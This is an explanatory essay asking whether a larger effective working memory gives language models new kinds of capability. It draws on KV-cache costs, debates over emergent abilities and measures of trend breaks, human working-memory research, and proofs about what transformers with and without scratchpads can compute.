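# Does a larger effective working memory give AI systems new kinds of capability?

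## What working memory means in a language model, and what would count as a new capability

A large language model is a neural network that extends a text one small piece at a time. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, which then stay the same while people use the model. Everything else that shapes an answer has to come from the text the model is processing: the user's question, any documents supplied with it, the conversation so far, and whatever the model has already written. Developers often call this text the model's working memory, by analogy with the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing mental arithmetic. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, uses the phrase this way and contrasts working memory with the far larger body of text used in training.

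The amount of text a model can take in at once has grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could take in about 1,500 words, according to AI Central's *The Context Window*, a newsletter article from February 2026. Anthropic's current models take in roughly 500 times as much. It matters for forecasting whether this growth gives AI systems abilities of a new kind or only more of the abilities they already had, because extending past trends will miss any change that the trends do not contain. The answer depends on what "a new kind" means, and people use the phrase for quite different things.

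### How a model uses text

Models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A 300-page book is roughly 100,000 tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that relates tokens to one another through an operation called attention. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the network compares the latest token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values. A token whose key matches well contributes a lot, however far back it is, so a definition on page 2 of a contract can affect what the model writes about page 90.

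The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them afresh each time. Engineers call the store the KV cache, and it is the nearest thing a transformer has to a physical working memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size for one piece of text as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

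where the 2 covers keys and values, and a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each. That makes 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes, and a text of one million needs 328, more than four Nvidia H100 chips hold between them. The model's weights take up 140.

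Longer text takes more computing time as well as more storage. While the model reads a prompt, each token attends to every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which roughly quadruples the comparisons but only doubles the rest of the network's work. Once the model starts writing, each new token requires a pass over the whole cache. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's text needs its own cache. *MosaicKV* (2026) gives figures for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, serving eight requests at once. At 128,000 tokens per request, the caches fill 128 gigabytes, eight times the size of the weights, and attention accounts for 84.7% of the time between one output token and the next. At one million tokens per request, the caches fill a terabyte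 and attention's share of the time reaches 97.9%.

Better designs have reduced the memory needed per token. DeepSeek-V2 compresses keys and values to 69,120 bytes per token, about a fifth of the Llama-3-70B figure, but Singh points out that the total still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Other designs let some layers drop old tokens altogether, so those layers lose direct access to the early text.

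### Three ways to enlarge the store

The most direct way to enlarge a model's working memory is to lengthen its context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. The window has to hold the instructions, conversation, documents, tool results, and the answer itself. A model with an 8,192-token window that has received 7,500 tokens of input has no room for a 1,500-token reply. A model that accepts a long input may still use it poorly. Raschka notes that an engineer can change a setting so that a model runs on longer inputs than it saw in training, and still get poor retrieval at those lengths. Researchers therefore distinguish the stated window from the effective context length, the longest input at which a model still meets a chosen accuracy on a chosen task, which long-context benchmarks are designed to measure. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes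 the decline with length as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff."

A scratchpad is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads while working out an answer. It uses up space in the context window instead of adding any. It helps because a partial result, such as the carried digit in a long addition, becomes a token that later steps can attend to. Without a scratchpad, the model has to get from question to answer within a fixed number of layers. Each scratchpad token also takes another run through the network, so a scratchpad adds computation as well as storage, and a gain from it may come from either.

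A memory tool keeps information outside the window, in files or a database. In the version described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, the model writes a request to list, read, create or edit a file, and the surrounding application carries it out and returns the contents to the window as ordinary text. The model also receives an automatic instruction to check its files before doing anything else and to assume that its window could be reset at any moment. When Anthropic had Claude play a Pokémon game, notes of this kind let it keep maps, tallies and combat strategies across thousands of steps and several resets. The store can be as large as the budget allows, but a stored fact can't affect the model's output until the model looks it up, and the model can only look up what it wrote down.

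Developers often combine memory tools with compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue past the context window's limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary itself and a developer can choose to keep the latest turns word for word. OpenAI offers a similar feature. Compaction lets a system work for longer, but it doesn't let the system hold more at once. The main reason to pair it with files is that it can discard a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

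A system's effective working memory is all the information it can use in its next step, through its window, scratchpad and memory tools. Using these does not change the model's weights. Training does, so it affects every user and every later request, while text in the window affects only one piece of work. If a user pastes in the grammar of an invented language, the model may translate with it quite well, which is an instance of in-context learning, but it will not know the language in a new conversation unless it is given the grammar again. Notes in a memory file last longer, but they also work only as text that the model rereads.

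Because a model's weights are separate from its working memory, an experimenter can freeze the weights, vary the memory and attribute any difference in the results to the memory. Comparing last year's model with this year's doesn't isolate the effect of memory, since the developer will have changed both.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it described "a qualitative shift" in how much context a model can use. The evidence, as AI Central reported it, was a test of finding several pieces of information in a million tokens of text. The new model scored 76% and its predecessor scored 18.5%. That is a large gain on one test. What kind of gain it is depends on which of three claims one means.

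One claim is that some tasks have a *hard threshold*, a memory size below which the task is impossible and above which it is possible. Repeating back a random string is a simple example. A system that can store only *k* bits has at most 2^*k* distinct states, which is too few to distinguish all the strings longer than *k* bits, so no amount of training will let it repeat every one of them. Showing that a hard threshold exists requires a proof. An experiment can show only that a particular model failed with a particular amount of memory, and another model or prompt might have succeeded. A threshold may also apply to one memory store but not to the whole system. For example, a model whose window is too small to hold two long contracts at once may still be able to compare them clause by clause if it has a notes file.

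A different claim is that progress shows a *break in trend*, meaning that some measure of performance rises well above its earlier trend. This claim concerns only when and how fast performance improves, so it can be true whatever the mechanism. The weakest claim is that there is a *practical crossing*, where performance rises smoothly along its existing trend and at some point passes a level that matters to people. An agent that gets stuck every twenty minutes needs constant supervision, while one that gets stuck once a day may not. An employer will treat the two very differently even if the improvement from one to the other came in small, steady steps.

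These claims can be true independently of one another. Suppose ten thousand tasks each require some minimum amount of memory, and these minimums are spread evenly over a wide range. As memory grows, each task goes from impossible to possible, but the number of solvable tasks rises linearly, without a break in the trend. A theorem about memory is therefore not enough alone to predict a surprise. Conversely, a company that suddenly spends ten times as much on a technology it already has may break a trend without crossing any hard threshold, so a surprising year does not show that anything was impossible the year before.

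### Measuring a break in trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a way of putting a number on such breaks. It expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress arrived early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, illustrates this with a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units amount to 100 years of progress at the old rate, and they took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For steady linear progress the general form is

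discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years elapsed.

Where progress has been exponential, the group does the same calculation on the logarithms of the values. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It adds "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

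The group looked at 38 historical trends, most of them chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at once, but only ten events produced a large and robust jump. Nuclear weapons were among the most extreme, at about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight. Computer chess ratings had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, didn't produce one either, although there were only two years of earlier data to compare it with.

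The result depends a good deal on the analyst's choices. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one expects a steeper, hyperbolic curve. Nuclear weapons made no clear difference when the metric is the cost of explosive power. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count a sudden catch-up after a century of stagnation as a discontinuity. The measure is also poor at detecting changes of pace. The land speed record's annual increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time of the first jet-powered cars, but a single straight line through all the records gives no jump of ten years' progress.

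The group's cut-offs suit ships and bridges better than AI. One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that the horizon at 50% success had been doubling about every seven months. Ten years at that pace is about 17 doublings, so a model would have to lengthen the horizon about 140,000-fold in one step to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A model that arrived one year early would lengthen it a little over threefold, and most forecasters would want to know about that. For AI it seems sensible to keep measuring jumps in years of progress but ignore the cut-offs.

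### How a scoring rule can make a smooth gain look sudden

Whether a trend appears to break can depend on what the vertical axis measures. If an attempt at a 50-step task counts as a success only when every step is right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^50. The table applies this to several values of *p*. Its last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*), to give the number of steps at which success falls to one half.

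| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct out of 50 | Whole task correct | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 49 | 36% | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 60% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% | 693 steps |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, but the success rate rises more than a hundredfold. A small test would make the difference look even larger. At a success rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing no successes, and the experimenter would probably report that the model cannot do the task.

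Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They were responding to then-influential reports of "emergent abilities", which large models have, small models lack, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities in much the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the observation that a model's average error in predicting a token tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. If a correct answer takes *L* tokens, exact-match accuracy is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the power *L*, so on long answers it stays near zero and then rises sharply.

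They tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When answers were scored by exact match, the models seemed to abruptly gain the ability to produce four- and five-digit answers as they got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be changed to correct them, performance improved gradually with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. The researchers also checked a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. Finally, they produced an apparently emergent ability in an image network by counting a picture as reconstructed only when its error fell below a cut-off they had chosen.

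The all-or-nothing score is still valid. Someone who needs all 50 steps done correctly gets almost nothing from a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.90 and a good deal from one at 0.99, so the improvement crosses a practical threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that the best metric may depend on what people want, and say explicitly that they have not shown emergent abilities to be impossible. But the per-step score is better for forecasting, because it was already rising while the all-or-nothing score stayed near zero.

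The formula is a simplification, and Sinha and colleagues measured how far real models depart from it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, so the task required neither planning nor outside knowledge. Most of the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time, partly because the text was getting longer and partly because models made more errors when the text contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned in a scratchpad first did not show this second effect. A calculation from first-step accuracy therefore overestimates the performance of a model whose accuracy declines in this way, and underestimates that of a model that corrects its own mistakes.

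### What survives a change of scoring rule

Later work has found cases that the scoring argument does not explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of three main sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all the models stayed at the level of guessing until their average prediction error fell to about 2.2. On the examination questions, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, showed the same pattern. But the Brier score, another continuous measure, was already improving before that point, which makes the evidence for a threshold less clear. Past 2.2, performance rose gradually, so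 the threshold, if it is one, marks where progress starts rather than a sudden jump.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, on which performance appears to jump whatever the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

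The most informative reply is that the size at which an ability seems to jump depends partly on luck. Developers usually train one model at each size, so a plot of ability against size has one point per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, varying only the random starting point among networks of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. The results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and runs that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error. But as the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size would have seen a sudden jump at a size determined partly by chance. No run succeeded with fewer than three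 layers or two attention heads per layer, but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

In that experiment, the same data contained a hard threshold, a smooth trend and an apparent leap, each in a different place. An apparent leap therefore does not by itself show that there is a hard threshold.

All of these studies varied the size of the model or the amount of training, and memory should be tested the same way. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring the same outputs under the original rule and a continuous one, using the results from below the jump to predict where it should occur, and comparing the prediction with the result. This procedure is easy to apply to memory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claimed jump should also hold up under different prompts and on different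 subsets of the test. To test memory, the experimenter would freeze the weights and double the context window several times. If accuracy per step went from 0.90 to 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, success on the 50-step task would go from 0.5% to 3%, 13% and 60%, and multiplying the per-step accuracy over 50 steps would fully explain the rise. If accuracy per step stayed at chance through two doublings and reached 0.99 on the third, that multiplication alone would not explain the jump.

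## What human working memory suggests

The idea that a larger memory might produce a new kind of thinking comes largely from psychology. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and those who can hold more tend to reason better. If this limit stops people from solving harder problems, a machine that can hold thousands of times more might solve problems that no person can. That inference fails if a larger memory doesn't cause the better reasoning, if people already overcome the limit with pen and paper, or if a context window is too unlike human working memory for the comparison to hold.

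### A limit of about four items

In psychology, working memory is the system that keeps information briefly available while a person thinks with it. The most influential account, by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, divides it into a store for sounds and words, a store for images, and a "central executive" that directs attention and processes the stores' contents. George Miller put its capacity at 7 ± 2 items. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to 4 ± 1, as *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts. The two figures describe different conditions. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the limit of about four appears when an experiment minimises help from long-term memory and from grouping.

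People can remember more by grouping items into larger units, which psychologists call chunking. The digits 149217891945 are too many for most people to remember, but someone who sees the years 1492, 1789 and 1945 has only three things to remember. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) points out that paragraphs consist of phrases, phrases of words, and words of letters. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing a list. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. So the limit applies to the number of chunks, and a person who has learned bigger chunks can hold more information. But the chunks have to be learned first,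 so chunking helps a doctor with a complicated but familiar case much more than it helps anyone with a problem whose parts are all new.

### Similar limits in other animals

Crows seem to hold about as many items in working memory as people do, which suggests that the number of items is not what makes human reasoning possible. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a test that other researchers had used with monkeys. A crow saw two to five coloured squares, waited while the screen was blank, and then pecked the square whose colour had changed. The birds were right about 95% of the time with two squares and 57% with five. With four squares, they remembered an estimated 3.1, which is within the range for monkeys and healthy people.

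Estimates vary with the test. Other studies put macaques at about two items. *The prefrontal cortex* reports a capacity of 2 ± 1 items for chimpanzees and 7 ± 1 for human adults. The human figure is close to Miller's, which includes the benefit of grouping, so some of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of test. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article in The Conversation, reports that chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-old children when they had to keep updating what they remembered. In 2007 a young chimpanzee beat three university students at remembering briefly displayed digits, but it had practised extensively and they had not. Two students who later practised beat it comfortably.

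Crows can hold nearly as many coloured squares in working memory as people can, but they can't do algebra, so capacity can't be the main difference. The ability to manipulate the stored items probably matters more. *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* separates storing objects from manipulating them, and notes that researchers have studied the limits of manipulation much less. Rhesus monkeys need more than three months of daily practice to plan three moves reliably, according to *The prefrontal cortex*. Balakhonov and Rose suggest that a high-capacity working memory is probably a prerequisite for higher cognition, but other abilities may also be needed.

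### How closely memory and reasoning go together

Among people, working memory capacity correlates strongly with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. A common test of fluid intelligence is Raven's matrices, in which each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews three estimates of the correlation. An average over 86 samples gave 0.48. An analysis of 14 data sets that combined several tests of each ability, which reduces the noise from any one test, gave 0.72. A reanalysis that addressed some methodological shortcomings gave 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so by these estimates working memory capacity and fluid intelligence share between 23% and 72% of their variation.

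One explanation is the capacity hypothesis, which holds that people reason less well because they can keep less in mind. *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands* traces it to an analysis of Raven's matrices by Carpenter and colleagues. Strong solvers found more abstract relations between the patterns than weak solvers did and kept track of more goals and rules, but only the second difference is clearly a matter of memory.

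The correlation may also be partly an artefact. Some studies used arithmetic to measure both memory and reasoning, so anyone good at arithmetic scored well on both. People who try harder may do better on every test. To find out whether memory itself affects reasoning, researchers have to change people's memory and see whether their reasoning changes too.

### What happens when researchers change it

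Hagemann and colleagues tried reducing people's available working memory. They gave 60 students 18 Raven's puzzles with a metronome beating once a second. On each beat, one group said a random digit, which occupies the central executive, the part of working memory that controls attention. Another group counted repeatedly from one to four, a third pressed four keys in order, and a fourth did only the puzzles. Saying random digits lowered scores and accounted for 15% of the variation in them. Counting and key-pressing, which mainly occupy working memory's two stores, had no detectable effect. When 60 other students did memory tests instead of puzzles, the same extra tasks accounted for 32% to 48% of the variation. Working memory therefore affects reasoning, but reasoning also depends on much else. The effect on reasoning came from occupying control of attention, whereas a larger context window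 adds storage.

The experiment also only reduced capacity. Other researchers have tried to increase it through training, often with the "n-back" task, in which a person watches or hears a sequence and reports when an item matches the one *n* steps earlier. An early study found that a few weeks of this training improved scores on intelligence tests, but better-controlled trials mostly failed to repeat the result. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults completed 20 sessions and were still better at the trained task six months later, but they did not improve on intelligence tests or even on other tests of working memory.

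Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled existing meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Its apparent effect on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, was 0.12 standard deviations, and this fell to 0.01 once they corrected for unpublished null results and counted only studies whose comparison group also did something mentally demanding. Small positive averages in this field can mislead. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* finds that in four of the five largest effects behind one such average, the comparison group got worse by more than the trained group improved.

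The best evidence on the other side comes from German primary schools. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes, with 572 children, to five weeks of daily training or to their normal lessons. The trained children showed no significant gain on Raven's matrices shortly afterwards, but they were 0.24 standard deviations ahead after six months and after a year. Three years later they were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. The researchers estimate that better working memory accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the gains in reasoning, geometry and reading.

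Sala and colleagues analyzed only tests given immediately after training, when the German children showed no gain in reasoning either, so these results contradict that analysis less directly than they seem to. The results still need to be replicated, because the Raven's result loses statistical significance under the researchers' strictest correction for testing many outcomes. The comparison classes also did no computer exercises of their own, so extra attention may have helped the trained children. If the effect is real, its timing suggests that better memory helped the children learn more over the following year rather than immediately improving their reasoning.

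The many null results are weaker evidence against the capacity hypothesis than they look, because training may fail to enlarge working memory. Sala and colleagues think the gains on similar memory tasks probably reflect skill at that type of task. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* points out that when training fails to transfer, it is hard to tell whether the link between working memory and reasoning is weak or the training didn't work. Engineers can avoid this problem with a language model by lengthening its context window directly. Nobody has given a person a much larger working memory, so the human trials don't show what one would do.

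### The case for larger memories in digital minds

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists better working memory among the advantages a machine could have over people, who can hold only four or five chunks in mind at once. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues in more detail that it could improve prediction. The psychologist Gary Klein reported that experts imagining how a situation will develop usually work with about three causes and six steps, and he suspected that working memory sets the limit. In one of his examples, a professor thought through inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, and couldn't work out any sequence of events. Computer models already handle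 thousands of variables, so an AI system that could combine them as flexibly as an expert does might predict much further ahead.

Sotala supports this with results from a forecasting tournament. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. But he thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. He takes this to mean that a small increase in the number of factors could bring a large gain. It could equally mean that choosing the right factors matters more than having room for many. The professor's main error supports this second interpretation. Unemployment rose more slowly than predicted because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants, a fact that was missing from the forecast and would have taken up very little memory.

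Human working memory may be so small because a larger one would need much more processing. If thinking involves comparing every item in mind with every other, 4 items make 6 pairs and 100 make 4,950. If it involves trying every possible combination of items, 20 items make more than a million. Transformers do compare items in pairs, and developers have handled the extra processing by adding hardware, which was not possible in the evolution of the brain.

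### Can people get the same benefit from tools?

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence has an upper bound and that improvements bring diminishing returns as a system approaches it. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, including unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can already get most of these through external tools such as notes and computers. On this view, a larger memory would make AI faster and more convenient but would not put it far beyond a person with these tools.

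The economics writer Noah Smith answered later in 2026 that tools may not be enough for some kinds of knowledge. Smith proposes that there are "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too complex and diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. A group of people can divide up a problem only if each member can summarise what they have found, and a pattern spread thinly across all the data might be lost in the summaries. A system that held all the data at once would not need to summarise it. Smith's main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently from examples. Smith suggests that economics, plasma physics and turbulence might contain similar patterns, but has not shown that they do.

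The language example is better evidence that such patterns exist than that finding them takes a large working memory. Language models learned to write during training, which adjusts their weights a small batch of text at a time, so they never held all of their training text in the context window. The example therefore shows that a system can absorb a diffuse pattern gradually. Showing that working memory matters would require a model with frozen weights to find a new pattern in a large body of data placed in its context window, and to fail when it received the same data in pieces with notes in between.

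Another of Smith's examples suggests that groups can sometimes use a pattern that no member could describe. The German company Zeiss makes exceptionally precise mirrors using many small techniques. Different employees know different ones, and nobody knows them all. Smith argues that AI could collect and improve such knowledge much faster, which would be valuable but would be a difference in speed rather than a new kind of capability.

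How well paper substitutes for holding information in mind depends on the task. Long multiplication needs only a few digits at a time, so paper removes the memory limit almost completely. Paper helps much less when the answer depends on a connection that nobody has thought to look for. If an investigator has 1,000 notes and two of them contradict each other, checking all 499,500 pairs at ten seconds each would take about 1,400 hours. If the contradiction only appears when three notes are read together, checking all 166 million combinations at the same rate would take more than 50 years without a break. An index would shorten the search only if the investigator knew what to index.

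A person with unlimited paper and time could, in principle, carry out any calculation that a computer can. The advantage of a larger working memory over notes is therefore speed, which can still make a hopeless job practical. This is a practical crossing rather than a hard threshold, in the terms used earlier. The same comparison applies within AI, where a memory tool resembles the investigator's notes and a context window resembles having all of them open on the desk.

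### From a brain to a context window

Sotala warns against treating a machine's memory as a bigger version of a person's, as both sides of this dispute do. Adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain would not give the simulated brain a larger working memory, because the limit may lie in how the brain's networks separate relevant information from irrelevant. A context window stores text word for word, whereas a person's working memory holds a few chunks whose meaning comes from years of learning. A language model's nearest equivalent to that learning is its weights.

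The history of language models gives a rough check on the analogy. Even GPT-3's small window held several hundred times as many items as a person can keep in mind, yet the model reasoned much worse than most adults, so lack of storage was clearly not what limited it. The models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment also had enough room when they lost count. The human correlation doesn't show how much more storage would help, because it comes from people whose capacities differ by only a few items, and context windows have grown by far more than that.

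The closest parallel to the human findings is between the central executive and a model's ability to pick out the right parts of its text. A window that holds all 1,000 of the investigator's notes lets the model compare the two that conflict, but the model will connect them only if its training has produced queries and keys that match. Otherwise, a longer window adds notes without helping the model connect them.

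## What theory proves about adding memory

Training determines how well a model connects the contents of its window. Theorists set training aside and ask which problems a type of model could solve with the best possible weights. They call this set of problems the model's expressive power. If a proof shows that no weights would work, no amount of training will enable that type of model to solve the problem. A proof that suitable weights exist is weaker evidence about real systems, because training may never find those weights.

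### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers. Within each layer, attention processes all the tokens at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. Theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when the depth stays constant as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

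Transformers that answer in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which mostly build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then join the circuits. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant, and it needs MAJORITY gates to compute attention's averages over many tokens. The proofs assume that the network stores each number with about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. With a constant number of bits, transformers can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates and provably can't take a majority vote on long inputs.

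TC0 still includes many problems, such as sorting and multiplying long numbers. It probably leaves out many problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The evidence for this involves NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and most theorists believe it contains others too, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The claims below about what a single pass can't do depend on conjectures of this kind.

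### Tracking five objects

The standard example of a step-by-step problem is tracking objects as they change places. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses a version with five objects in positions A to E and a list of swaps. The table works through six swaps.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | coin | ring | bell | die |
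| Swap A and B | coin | key | ring | bell | die |
| Swap B and C | coin | ring | key | bell | die |
| Swap D and E | coin | ring | key | die | bell |
| Swap A and D | die | ring | key | coin | bell |
| Swap C and E | die | ring | bell | coin | key |
| Swap B and D | die | coin | bell | ring | key |

A model with a scratchpad can write these rows one at a time. Each row depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so later rows take no more work than earlier ones. The scratchpad grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

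Without a scratchpad, the model has to get from the list of swaps to the last row in one pass. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each position appears in the list is not enough. If the second swap came before the first, positions A, B and C would hold the ring, the key and the coin instead of the coin, the ring and the key. But the model could merge swaps in pairs. A few layers could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, and do the same for 3 and 4 and for 5 and 6 in parallel. The next few layers could merge those results, and so on. Six swaps need three rounds of merging, a thousand need ten, and a million need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

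A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 makes it unlikely that a cleverer method could need only a constant number of rounds. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete, so a TC0 method for it would give a TC0 method for every problem in NC1. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that the problem is just as hard when only neighbouring objects swap. Working out a chess position from a list of moves is just as hard too, since *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows how to encode any rearrangement of five objects as a sequence of moves by five chess pieces.

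Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so storing the current one takes less than seven bits. The scratchpad therefore mostly adds sequential steps here rather than storage, but those steps still have to record something. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Scratchpads filled with dots, which add computation but record no results, helped much less than scratchpads that recorded a running answer, even when there were far more dots than input tokens.

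### How the gain depends on the scratchpad's length

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computing power a transformer gains as its scratchpad gets longer. They compared transformers with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that can run any algorithm by reading and writing one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape.

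| Scratchpad length for *n* input tokens | Length when *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | All regular languages, including the swap problem |
| Proportional to *n*² | About 1 million | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
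| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once, from left to right. A machine with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can solve the swap problem.

The positive results hold because a transformer can use one scratchpad token to record one step of a Turing machine. The difficult part is working out what is on the machine's tape, which the transformer doesn't have. The transformer adds up the machine's earlier movements to find its current position, then attends to the most recent token written at that position and reads off the symbol. A transformer with a scratchpad of *t* tokens can therefore reproduce *t* steps of any Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer with a *t*-token scratchpad on an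 input of length *n* in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so a transformer with a polynomial-length scratchpad can't solve any problem outside P.

Merrill and Sabharwal's original limit allowed for a small gain from logarithmic scratchpads, but they knew of no problem where such a scratchpad would help. The limit in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey is tighter and puts these transformers back in TC0. Li, Liu and colleagues reach similar conclusions with constant precision in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). In their construction, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time, so *T* tokens are enough for a circuit with *T* gates.

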